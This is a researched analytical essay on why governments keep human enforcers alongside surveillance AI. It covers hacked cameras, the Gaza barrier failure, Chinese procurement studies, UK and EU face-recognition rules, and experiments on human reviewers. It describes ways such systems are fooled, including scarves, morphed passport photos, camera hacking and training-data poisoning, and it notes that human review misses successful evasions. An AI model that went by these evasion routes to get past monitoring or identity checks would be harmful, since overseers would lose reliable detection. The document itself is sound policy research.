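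Russia disconnected only the cameras that affected the ruler's own safety and kept the rest to watch the public. Other rulers could do the same. A camera outside a leader's home endangers the leader in a way that a camera in a distant suburb does not, so fear of assassination is a reason to remove or isolate only a few cameras. It is doubtful that this worked well in Moscow, since an independent Ukrainian hacker told the Financial Times that cameras in the city, and even around the Kremlin, were "still working and regularly hacked".

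Sealing off a network also makes the ruler more dependent on the people who run it. Kang and Mednick point out that a single disloyal insider can compromise a system with no internet connection. Putin would then rely on the loyalty of engineers, much as other rulers rely on the loyalty of guards. Kyiv Post mentions news reports, based on an unverified document, that he fears a coup from within the political and security elite. A ruler with that fear would probably not feel safer with fewer cameras and more armed men around him.

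India's rules against Chinese cameras predate the hack in Tehran, although The Irish Times presents the 1 April 2026 deadline for banning the cameras as part of the alarm that followed it. According to The Pioneer's *CCTV norms tightened, Chinese companies hit*, the government introduced the rules in April 2024 and gave manufacturers two years to comply. The Week's *CCTV companies to sell only made-in-India products from Apr 1* (2026) adds that the government had already barred sales of uncertified cameras in April 2025, but let traders sell off imported stock until the end of March 2026. The hack therefore cannot have caused the policy, though it may have made officials less willing to grant another extension.

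The Indian rules require a certificate for any internet-connected camera on sale, and its manufacturer has to disclose where critical components come from. Electronics For You, a trade publication, describes tests of encryption and resistance to tampering, in some cases with simulated cyberattacks. The rules do not name China, but traders told The Week that no Chinese company's cameras had received a certificate.

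Officials had some grounds for concern about spying. *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (Krishnan, 2026) recounts an allegation from March that Pakistan's intelligence service had used cheap, solar-powered Chinese cameras for espionage in northern India. The cameras used the mobile phone network and could work independently of any other system. Certifying the cameras that the police buy would not stop a spy from installing his own, though a ban on selling uncertified models makes such cameras harder to get.

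India also plans to replace equipment. A minister in Delhi's government said on 1 April that the city would gradually remove the cameras it had bought from the Chinese company Hikvision and install others. China itself is investing in more advanced cameras and software that interpret scenes, recognise patterns of behaviour and find footage from a written request, according to procurement records cited by The Irish Times. A rival that hacked into such a network could use these tools to do much of its searching.

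### Gaza: a barrier with few soldiers behind it

Israel completed a new barrier around the Gaza Strip in December 2021. *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*, published by the Israeli business newspaper Globes a month after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, describes a fence with almost no soldiers on it. The army had reduced the units stationed in the area and used electronics instead. It relied on cameras, sensors above and below ground, and vehicle patrols. Staff watched the camera footage from control rooms, and there were remote-controlled guns along the fence.

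Hamas disabled the cameras and the guns with drones anyone can buy online. Israel's second line of observation was three balloons, but they had all stopped working weeks earlier, and the army had postponed repairs until after the holidays. The attackers cut through the fence with explosives and bulldozers (Harding, 2024, *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*). They quickly reached the nearby bases and knocked out communications there, so the soldiers could not call for reinforcements.

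A cheap method had disabled many posts at once because they shared a weakness. Avner Barnea, a former officer of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told Globes that the guns stood in plain view and everybody knew where they were. Eviatar Matania, who founded Israel's cyber directorate, concludes that such technology always needs a backup so that no single failure can bring everything down. He cites the air force, which flies several models of aircraft partly for this reason. A backup need not be human, and the balloons would have provided one if they had worked.

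Hamas knew that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, could listen to telephones across Gaza. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, think it likely that Hamas members also misled the unit by saying what its listeners wanted or expected to hear. The equipment would have recorded such conversations accurately, and the people deceived were analysts and commanders, who already believed that Hamas did not want a war.

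Other people had foreseen Hamas's attack. Weeks beforehand, Israel's Unit 8200 described an exercise in which Hamas fighters practised storming an army post and planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 they later took. A junior officer wrote three warnings in six months. The young women who watched the border cameras spent a year reporting suspicious activity near the fence, including attempts to disable the cameras. Senior officers mostly ignored or dismissed these warnings. Harding concludes that Israel probably failed more in analysis and organisation than in collecting information.

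Harding also gives a version from army sources that is less flattering to the junior staff. In it, Unit 8200 drew no clear conclusions from the exercise and did not send its report to the highest-ranking officers. A junior intelligence officer recognised its importance on 1 October but discussed it only with other junior people. Both versions attribute the failure to people, though they differ on who was responsible.

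These warnings make it hard to use the Gaza barrier as an argument for or against human enforcers. The observers understood what they were seeing, which is a reason to keep people watching the screens. But they saw it through cameras, and people also made the decisions that wasted their work. Jones and Pinfold trace those decisions to politics. Israel's government had chosen to contain Hamas in Gaza, and intelligence officers deferred to the assumption that containment was working. A larger garrison with the same commanders might have received the same orders.

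The number of soldiers near Gaza also depended on those assumptions. Jones and Pinfold write that the army had 32 battalions in the West Bank on the eve of the attack and only two around Gaza, because it expected trouble in the West Bank. Automation may have made commanders more comfortable with leaving so few there, but even without it they would have had to find troops for the West Bank.

The barrier was also much less automated than the public had heard. The Jerusalem Post summarises an investigation by the Israeli channel N12, in which an officer said two robots patrolled the fence when journalists came and otherwise did nothing. Only 122 million shekels of a budget of about 5 billion (2.4 percent) went to the fence above ground, and most of the rest paid for underground defences against tunnels. Another officer said the fence could have delayed attackers by only 15 minutes and was not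 built to withstand explosives or even a tractor. Hamas tested the fence in the weeks before the attack, once by blowing up a structural beam, and the army did not respond.

Israel's defence ministry replied that it had built the fence to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives, and that the sensors had given early warning. If that is right, the equipment did roughly what its designers intended and the army expected too much of it. N12's sources imply instead that Israel paid for a smart barrier it did not get. Neither account describes an opponent tricking an AI, and even the guns needed a person to operate them.

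### How Israel changed its intelligence service

Israel is the clearest case of a state that went back to relying more on people after a failure of this kind. The Japan Times reported 22 months after the attack that military intelligence was reviving a programme to recruit high school students who study Arabic, and was training all its troops in Arabic and Islam. It planned to rely less on technology and to build up a group of spies and analysts who know the Yemeni, Iraqi and Gazan dialects and understand radical Islamic doctrine.

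These reforms address the mistake of misreading an enemy's intentions. A microphone can pick up a threat, but somebody has to judge whether the speaker means it, or knows that Israel is listening. Recruiting human sources would also help. Jones and Pinfold note an accusation that Israel found it harder to recruit agents close to Hamas after withdrawing from Gaza in 2005, though they cannot confirm it. Human sources can also lie, and a double agent can be more convincing than a staged telephone call.

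According to Israel National News, summarising a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, the army doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and gave its brigades specialists in human sources, images, intercepted signals and public information. It also introduced systems that shorten the time between identifying a target and firing at it. The officers in charge said that neither technology nor greater battlefield capability would be enough without a change of attitude, above all a willingness to listen when junior soldiers contradict their superiors.

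Israel therefore added both people and machines, and most of the new people interpret information or advise combat units rather than guard a fence. Its later successes gave it little reason to distrust technology in general. The operation against Khamenei relied on human sources, but it also depended on machines that could search more video than Arabic speakers could watch. The army also promoted the general who had led the barrier project.

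The Israeli reforms support the objection, but only indirectly. They show that a state can respond to deception by investing in human judgment, even when it has some of the best surveillance technology available. But the deception that prompted the reforms had misled human judgment. A ruler who drew the same lesson would want better analysts, and might still automate work such as checking passports.

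### Border crossings, private cameras and a fugitive

Kang and Mednick report that Russia hacked cameras in Kyiv in 2024 and at border crossings in 2025. The border case is good evidence that such attacks happen, but they mention it only in passing and don't describe any response by the border authorities. A smuggler who could see through a customs service's cameras would know which lanes officers were searching. Adding officers would not solve this, because he would see them too.

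Many of the cameras that expose a state's forces do not belong to the state. Israeli media reported that Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel before the October 2023 attack and used them to follow army patrols. In June 2025, after Iranian missiles hit Tel Aviv, a former Israeli cyber official told people on the radio to switch off their home cameras or change the passwords, according to Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025). Iran was apparently using the cameras to see where its missiles had landed. In March 2026, Israel's cyber directorate said it had warned hundreds of owners whose cameras Iran had targeted.

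Hacking continued after the warnings. Walla's *מאות מצלמות נפרצו בישראל* (2026), a Hebrew report on suspected Iranian spying, says that more than 250 cameras in Israel were hacked within a year. One, in a chicken coop in the north, revealed the movements of security forces. Deciding whether to automate the army would not have prevented this, because the camera belonged to a farm and the people it exposed were human soldiers.

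Gulf monarchies took a more coercive approach during the war with Iran. They banned residents from filming or streaming the effects of Iranian strikes. One scholar told Kang and Mednick that this was partly because Iran's military could exploit the footage. The United Arab Emirates arrested dozens of people for sharing videos. Fear of hostile surveillance thus created work for human police, but they were enforcing limits on residents' filming rather than replacing the government's own cameras.

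The case of Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who planned the October 2023 attack, is the closest to the evasion that researchers study. Israel and its allies spent a year looking for him with some of their most advanced systems, including software designed to pick out his long stride in crowds. Militant groups in the region avoid such systems by writing messages by hand and using old telephone lines. In October 2024 Israeli forces killed Sinwar in what the military described as a chance encounter. A drone filmed him shortly before he died but failed to recognise him because he was wearing goggles and had wrapped a scarf tightly over his distinctive ears.

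The scarf would have stopped a soldier from recognising him too. But troops fighting in an area can come across a man without knowing who he is, which a search that depends on recognising him can't do. This is an advantage of having people on the ground, but an armed robot on patrol would have it too.

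## Do governments that adopt AI employ fewer enforcers, and why do they keep the rest?

Purchasing and hiring records cover thousands of routine decisions, while wars and assassinations show how a few governments reacted to a shock. If the fourth premise is right and officials fear that opponents will manipulate AI, the records should show them buying it cautiously, especially when opponents are most active, and keeping the officers it could replace.

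### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), which examines face recognition in China's prefectures, each usually a city and the countryside around it. Cao, Li and Yue's study of censorship software has the same title.

1. They collected almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition. About 28,000 of the contracts were with the police, border control and other public security bodies.
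2. They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott, in news reports from 2014 to 2020.
3. They tested whether a prefecture with more unrest in one quarter bought more face recognition in the next.
4. They used the weather to check that the unrest caused the purchases.
5. They tested whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where the police already had more face recognition.

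The third step fits this equation to the data:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + local conditions + error

The prefecture effect accounts for permanent differences between prefectures, such as a large police budget, and the quarter effect accounts for nationwide changes. Purchases and unrest are both measured in standard deviations, and β was about 0.2. This means that 18 more incidents in a quarter led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, when the average prefecture had 2.4 incidents and signed 1.7 contracts. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it and then fell back. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

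A booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, without one causing the other. Weather helps rule this out, because a thunderstorm can change whether people protest on a given day but has no obvious direct effect on how much software the police buy three months later. The economists used an algorithm to pick, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, those that best predicted local unrest on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest that the weather predicted led to an even larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also damage the local economy, but the result held after they allowed for local income and tax revenue.

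The fifth step tests whether the purchases reduced unrest. Where the police had an average stock of face recognition, a one-unit rise in weather that favors unrest raised unrest by 0.92 units. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the rise was 0.69 units, a quarter less. Cameras combined with face recognition software cut the effect of the weather by at least half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. Face recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect, so the result probably isn't due to well-run cities buying more technology and also having fewer protests. The evidence is clearest for protests and weak for public demands.

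These results count against the fourth premise. Local police bought more AI just after unrest, when their opponents had the most reason to fool it. The unrest figures already reflect any masks and other tricks people used in those years, and face recognition still reduced unrest on average.

But the contracts end in 2019, before police began using language models, and the four economists did not measure what officials thought about manipulation. The buyers were also local police departments, whose chiefs need to prevent unrest in their own districts. A weakness shared by every camera in China would mainly threaten the national leadership, so a local chief could reasonably ignore it even though the ruler should worry about it.

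Other governments buy surveillance AI in similar circumstances. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other states to import it, and especially likely to import it from China after unrest at home. A Chinese supplier could build a backdoor into the software it sells them. These governments apparently worry more about unrest, though some may never have considered the risk of a backdoor.

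### Fewer patrol officers, more desk officers

*AI-tocracy* also contains some of the only direct evidence on staffing. Its hiring data come from a company that trains applicants for public jobs and lists police vacancies. In the year after a prefecture bought more face recognition, its police hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The economists attribute this to the software doing some of the watching that patrols used to do, while people are still needed to analyse what it finds.

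The effect on hiring is modest and uncertain. An increase of one standard deviation in contracts was associated with a drop of 0.072 standard deviations in hiring, or about six fewer recruits a year in a prefecture that would otherwise hire 59. The margin of error runs from 13 fewer recruits to no change, so the result is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The shift to desk work is better established. The share of hires going to desk jobs, about 44 percent in an average department, rose by four or five percentage points.

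Hiring fewer recruits also doesn't necessarily make a force much smaller. If a force of 1,000 loses 59 officers a year and hires 53 instead of 59, it still has 940 after ten years. The economists also did not use the weather to isolate the effect on hiring, so the decision to hire less may have led to the adoption of the software. A police chief who had decided to spend less on patrols and more on technology would have produced the same pattern.

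The officers in these data are also local police, not the soldiers an insecure ruler worries about most. A city that hires six fewer patrol officers reduces the ruler's dependence on the army only to the extent that fewer protests grow large enough to need soldiers. The shift to desk work changes who could betray the state. An analyst may be able to hide an alert from every patrol in the city, whereas a patrol officer can ignore one suspect.

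### Gates, towers and robots at the border

Border agencies have automated many checks, but recent deployments mostly add machines to existing staff. In November 2025, Britain tested live face recognition at the ferry port of Holyhead to find people who had returned despite a deportation order. Immigration officers and two police forces worked alongside the cameras for three days, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025). The Home Office's *IE LFR SOP V2.0*, a manual for such operations, lists a command team, an operator, officers who approach suspects, and system engineers.

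Police in the London district of Croydon needed fewer people at their facial recognition cameras. Staff monitored the cameras remotely, but other officers still waited in the street to stop and arrest people, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

The United States is paying for both machines and people. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 gave Customs and Border Protection about $4.1 billion to hire and train staff and about $6.2 billion for border technology. It barred the agency from spending that money on surveillance towers unless they had passed tests of their autonomous capabilities, meaning software that picks out people and vehicles an agent would otherwise have to spot on a screen. Congress evidently didn't expect the towers to make agents unnecessary.

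Away from the border, US immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to search government databases of faces and fingerprints while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and protesters, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The app makes each agent more productive, which can be a reason to employ more of them. Automation at the border itself is still incomplete. McConvey (2026), in *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system*, notes that the United States has extended biometric checks to land crossings but has not worked out how to screen people in vehicles or finished its checks on people leaving the country.

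New systems can need more staff at first. The European Union began registering foreign visitors' faces and fingerprints at its borders in October 2025. Two months later ACI Europe, the airports' trade association, complained that border checks were taking up to 70 percent longer, and blamed a shortage of border guards as well as faulty kiosks. In China, the robot maker UBTech won a contract in November 2025 to supply humanoid robots to border crossings in Guangxi, where they were to guide travellers, help with patrols and move goods, none of which involves arresting anyone.

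Automated checks may not reduce the number of officers, as a hypothetical port illustrates. The port handles 20,000 passengers a day, and an officer needs 30 seconds to check each one. When a check finds a wanted person, two officers spend three hours on the case. The port then installs automated gates, which take over 80 percent of the checks.

| Situation | Wanted people found per day | Officers checking | Officers handling cases | Total |
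|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 2 | 21 | 1.5 | about 22 |
| Gates | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | about 6 |
| Gates with a longer watchlist | 10 | 4 | 7.5 | about 12 |
| Gates with a much longer watchlist | 25 | 4 | 19 | about 23 |

The gates save 16 officers if the state looks for the same people as before, but the savings disappear if it uses the gates to look for many more. Britain may be widening its search. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the Home Office is considering live face recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events.

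None of these real deployments comes with a count of officers at the same crossing before and after automation. They show that governments can automate and hire at the same time, but not how many officers they would have employed without the machines. They also suggest that governments may keep officers simply because today's machines can recognise a wanted person but usually can't arrest one, a reason that has nothing to do with manipulation.

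### Four reasons for keeping a person in charge

Governments give four other kinds of reasons for keeping people even where a machine could do the work, and each would lead them to keep people in different posts.

| Reason | The need for people ends when | Posts that stay human longest |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Attacks stop working | Those where opponents gain most from a false result |
| Ordinary error | The machine makes fewer mistakes than an officer | Those where a mistake does most harm |
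| Legal responsibility | The law lets a machine decide | Whoever has to justify the decision |
| Political control | The ruler trusts the machine's operators more than the officers | Commanders and the ruler's own guards |

A government can have all four reasons at once, but only the first supports the objection. A government that keeps officers for legal reasons might replace them if the law changed, even if the machine were still easy to fool.

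### Britain's rules for immigration officers

Britain has published its reasons for keeping human enforcers in unusual detail. Immigration Enforcement (2026), the part of the Home Office that pursues people who break immigration law, issued its policy on live face recognition in February. When a camera raises an alert, a trained operator judges whether the faces match and whether to send officers, who make further checks before deciding what to do. A senior official must authorise each operation in advance, explain why it is legal, necessary and proportionate, and ensure that staff are trained and accountable.

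The UK's updated rules of 8 October 2026 extend live facial recognition from criminal cases to civil breaches of immigration law. They still forbid officers to act on an automated alert alone, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). They also set accuracy thresholds (McConvey, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, 2026).

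In the February policy, Immigration Enforcement lists civil liberties, false matches, large-scale monitoring and automated decisions as the concerns that have drawn particular scrutiny. These are matters of ordinary error and legal responsibility, and the list does not include deliberate deception.

The policy does mention things that make a camera miss someone, such as a head covering, eating, smoking or looking down. It treats them as properties of the person that affect accuracy, just as poor light does, but all four are also easy ways to evade the camera on purpose. To measure how often the system misses people, the agency can put its own staff on a test watchlist and have them walk past. This would measure evasion only if some of the staff tried not to be recognised.

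The human check also guards only against false alerts. It takes place after an alert, so it can save an innocent traveller from arrest, but it does not prompt anyone to look again at a wanted person the camera missed. If fear of evasion had shaped the rules, they would probably also require officers to check some people who had not triggered an alert.

Accuracy seems unlikely to be the whole explanation either. London's Metropolitan Police reported only one false alert among nearly half a million faces scanned in Croydon, though Statewatch points out that the force had not released the full evaluation. At the rate Immigration Enforcement uses to illustrate how to calculate errors, one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, there would have been almost 500. If the police figure is right, checking every alert prevents few wrongful stops, yet the government kept the human decision when it extended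 the cameras to new cases in October. This fits a legal reason better than a technical one, because somebody has to be answerable for a stop however rarely the cameras are wrong.

A reviewer who correctly confirms a face match may also stop the wrong person if the watchlist is wrong. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in Home Office databases could put people on a watchlist by mistake, The Dispute Index reports. She had seen earlier errors in electronic visas. A corrupt official could also delete a smuggler's name from the list, and neither the camera nor the officer beside it would detect the change.

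The government now plans a law covering police use of face recognition and similar technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties and an independent body to monitor compliance. It aims both to help the police adopt new technology and to limit how they use it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which announced the plan to the public, promised that the police would use the technology fairly and safely. Such a promise addresses fear of the police rather than the risk that people will try to fool the cameras.

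### Europe assigns manipulation to engineers

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to protect them against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components, and inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 14 separately requires human oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and stop it.

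European legislators thus made human overseers responsible for protecting the public from AI systems, and left defending those systems against attackers to engineers. The two roles overlap somewhat, since overseers must also be able to notice when a system behaves abnormally, which might be a sign of an attack. But an agency that feared manipulation could comply with Article 15 by buying better software, without keeping additional officers.

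The Act's strictest staffing rule applies to systems that identify people from their faces or other body measurements. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule might also hinder bribery, but national or EU law can waive it for policing, migration and border control if legislators consider it disproportionate, and those are the areas where smugglers and fugitives have the most to gain from bribery.

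Two other gaps limit what we can learn about enforcers from the Act. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it contains no rule about soldiers or spies. It also leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as ordinary passport gates, where morphed photographs work best.

### Chinese warnings about deception

Chinese institutions discuss manipulation more directly. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public about data poisoning and mentioned public safety among the areas at risk. It said that a model's harmful output rose by 11.2 percent when false text made up 0.01 percent of its training data. (Souly and colleagues found two months later that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.) The ministry recommended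 supervising the sources of data, assessing risks and cleaning up contaminated material, but it did not advise police forces to keep more officers.

The ministry's warning is good evidence that a powerful part of the Chinese state knows about the first premise. It is weaker evidence of fear, because a security agency gains authority by identifying new threats. Chinese police forces have also kept buying AI.

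Military writers come closest to the fourth premise. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI in war. The specialists who wrote them doubted that the armed forces could yet trust AI in combat, partly because an enemy might interfere with its data and networks. They saw deception as a reason to be careful about giving machines authority. However, they were thinking of a foreign army with electronic weapons, not protesters. They were also writing for other specialists, and some may have wanted money for research on the problems they described.

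China's leaders also have a political reason to keep human commanders. The Communist Party controls the army through party committees and political officers inside its units. A political officer can report a disloyal colonel, but would need quite different skills to find out whom a group of autonomous drones will obey. Leaders who insist on human command may therefore be protecting a system of control that works, and they would have reason to do so even if nobody could hack or deceive the drones.

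### Officers who defer to the machine

US immigration enforcement shows that a government can keep its officers without relying on their judgment. Tech Policy Press' *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All in Danger* cites reporting that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) treats a match from its facial recognition app as definitive identification. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the agency had indicated that officers could disregard evidence of citizenship. The article is an opinion piece against the practice, and Thompson is a political opponent of the administration.

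If the account is accurate, these officers do the physical work and the software decides who people are, so someone who fooled the app would also fool the officer. The size of a police force is therefore a poor measure of how far its government trusts AI. A better measure would be how many decisions officers can overrule a machine on, and how often they do.

### Why public statements are weak evidence

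Governments have good reasons not to reveal a fear of manipulation. An agency that announced it was keeping officers because its gates were easy to fool would encourage smugglers to try, and would embarrass the minister who bought the gates. A ruler who relies on people believing that the cameras see everything has even more to lose by admitting a weakness. The absence of manipulation from the British list of concerns could therefore reflect either a lack of interest or secrecy.

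Public warnings are unreliable for the opposite reason, because officials can exaggerate a danger to win money, powers or influence abroad. Officials also tailor statements about human oversight to their audience. In Britain, courts, regulators and voters ask about privacy and mistakes, so officials address those concerns. An autocrat who promises human control may be trying to reassure foreign governments, or his own generals, who would object to being replaced.

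Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. The shutdown of cameras around Russia's leaders after Ali Khamenei's death is an example, though it concerned hacking and did not replace the cameras with officers. Internal documents would also be stronger evidence, especially if they recorded a decision to keep a post after a failed security test. Such documents sometimes emerge through leaks, court cases or the fall of a government.

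Researchers could also combine purchasing and hiring records, as the study of Chinese prefectures did, and add the dates on which attacks became public. Suppose 40 border agencies use one supplier's gates and 40 use another's, and someone publishes a way to fool the first supplier's gates. A year later, the agencies with the vulnerable gates have increased their manual checks by 12 percent and the others by 4 percent. The difference of eight percentage points is an estimate of how much the published attack increased manual checks.

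The agencies might still have been reacting to the embarrassment of a failure, whatever its cause. The researchers would need a second comparison, with agencies whose gates had made an equally well-publicised mistake without an attacker. If those agencies had increased their manual checks by seven percentage points more than their peers, fear of manipulation would account for only one of the eight points. If they had hardly increased them, fear of manipulation would more likely explain all eight.

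Even this design would miss agencies that repaired their gates quickly and needed no extra staff. It would also depend on records that border agencies and police forces sometimes publish but palace guards and intelligence services almost never do.

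## Does a human reviewer make an AI system harder to cheat?

A person working alongside an AI system can do three jobs: confirm alerts by judging whether the system was right to flag somebody, notice people it wrongly let through, and take over when it breaks down or an attacker gains control of it. The objection's fifth premise, that keeping people reduces the risk of manipulation, may hold for some of these jobs but not others. Official rules on human oversight mostly concern confirming alerts.

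### What a reviewer never sees

Suppose 20 wanted men walk past a watchlist camera, and ten of them have wrapped scarves around their faces. The system flags the other ten, along with 90 innocent people. A perfect reviewer clears all 90 and sends the police after the right ten. But the reviewer sees only the people the system flagged, which doesn't include the ten men in scarves, so the police catch half of the wanted men, as they would have without the reviewer.

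A border gate does the opposite and raises an alert when a face does not match. An impostor whose mask or blended photograph fools the gate walks through unchecked, because the officer deals only with travellers the gate refused. In both cases, a successful deception raises no alert, so the human reviewer never sees it.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* gives two reasons for keeping people in identity checks. People can decide when automated matching is not appropriate and handle exceptions when the technology fails. To do either, they need to see more than a list of alerts.

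### How well officers match faces

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office on a normal working day. Students walked up to the officers' desks, and a laptop showed a photo for ten seconds. The photo was of either the student or the most similar-looking person in a small group. The students did not know which, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer. The officers accepted 14 percent of the wrong photos and rejected 6 percent of the right ones.

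In some ways this task was easier than real work. The photos were only days old, and the experimenters chose each look-alike from about 17 students of the same sex, whereas a smuggler can search a much larger group for a match. Long-serving officers did no better than recent recruits. On a standard test of face matching, the officers scored 79 percent and the general population 81 percent. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right.

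Sending refused travellers to an officer can therefore help impostors. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts five in every 100 well-prepared impostors and sends the other 95 to an officer who performs like those in Sydney. The officer accepts about 13 of them, so about 18 get in instead of five. A real officer would know that the gate had refused the traveller and might look harder or ask questions, but would also know that most people the gate refuses are honest.

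Searching a database is harder still. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, and a person decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* found that passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day made mistakes on about half the lists in a test and did no better than untrained students.

People also miss more impostors when impostors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which participants missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs of faces when these made up half the test, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. At a border, far fewer than one traveller in ten is an impostor.

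But averages hide large differences between people. Some of the Sydney officers made no mistakes on some tests, while others scored below 70 percent where guessing would have given 50. White and colleagues therefore recommend selecting staff for their ability. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared two groups who perform exceptionally well, super-recognisers and forensic examiners. Super-recognisers, who have an unusual talent for faces, decided quickly and confidently and were biased towards answering "same person". Forensic examiners were about as accurate but slow and careful, and showed no bias towards either answer. An agency worried about impostors would want its officers to work like the examiners, but that would be too slow at every gate.

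### Blended passport photos

Officers are worse at detecting morphs. In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022), Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues tested 469 professionals, mostly government employees, from more than 40 countries. The participants judged 400 pairs of photos, each with one trusted photo and one suspect photo. Most then judged 180 suspect photos with nothing to compare them to. Each score below is the average of the share of morphs detected and the share of genuine photos accepted, so guessing would give 50 percent.

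| Group | With a trusted photo | Suspect photo alone |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 57% | not tested |
| Border guards | 65% | 55% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63% | 57% |
| Face comparison experts | 73% | 65% |
| Best algorithm tested, on digital photos | 98% | 73% |

The best algorithm's 98 percent score probably overstates its accuracy, since the best detectors of this type did less well in NIST's own tests. The human scores may also be too high. Only 16 of the 400 pairs contained two genuine photos, so the participants had good reason to expect morphs, unlike an officer who may never knowingly have seen one. They improved with practice, from 58 percent on the first hundred pairs to 69 percent on the last. They also saw their scores periodically during the test, which may have helped, and a training course could do the same.

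At these error rates, an officer's judgement adds little to a detector's. Take the airport where a detector flagged about 500 innocent travellers a day and caught three or four of the five people using morphed passports. Suppose officers check every flagged photo and do roughly as well as the professionals did, missing 37 percent of the morphs and wrongly suspecting 37 percent of the genuine photos. They would clear about 315 innocent travellers, but also one or two of the people the detector had caught. About 185 innocent travellers and two people using morphed passports would still be flagged.

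Reviewers can do better if they have evidence other than the face. They can take fingerprints, ask for a second document or question the traveller about the passport application. Biometric Update reports that NIST's Mei Ngan also suggests comparing a photo submitted for a passport renewal with everyone in the database. A morph may match two people, whereas a genuine photo should closely match only one, and an officer can then investigate both.

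### When the machine suggests an answer

Reviewers usually know the system's decision when they judge a face, and several experiments have measured how this affects their accuracy. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports a test of 160 people without a time limit and a reanalysis of data from 101 people in an earlier study. The researchers told all three groups how accurate the system was.

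| Participants | People alone | People with the machine's answer | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129, with limited viewing time | 65% | 79% | 92% |
| 160, without a time limit | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| 101, from the earlier study | 76% | 85% | 98% |

Seeing the machine's answer made people more accurate, but on average they still did worse than the machine alone, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. Mueller and colleagues told participants that the system was more than 99.9 percent accurate, and it made no mistakes on the 160 pairs in the study. None of the 110 participants followed it on every pair, which would have given them a perfect score.

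These experiments don't show that reviewers are useless against an attacker. The machines were nearly always right, so the best strategy was to agree with them. But an impostor who has learned to fool the gate presents only cases in which the machine is wrong, and we can infer little from the overall averages about how well reviewers would handle those cases.

In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants' accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell after they saw its answer, by 31 percent when they had ten seconds to look and by about 45 percent when they had two or five. Each person saw only six such pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* also concludes that overruling a wrong answer is harder than making the right identification independently. Carragher and colleagues found that participants who trusted the system more gained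 more from it. An agency that picked reviewers for that trust would do well in ordinary use but badly against an impostor who could fool the software.

Human reviewers catch false matches better when they can't see the machine's answer. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of strangers whom commercial systems had wrongly matched, without telling them what the systems had decided. The volunteers missed between 8.5 and 21 percent of the false matches. This is encouraging, but three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers readier to answer "different". They also recognised only 67 percent of the genuine matches, so an agency that let them overrule the system would have turned away a third of those travellers.

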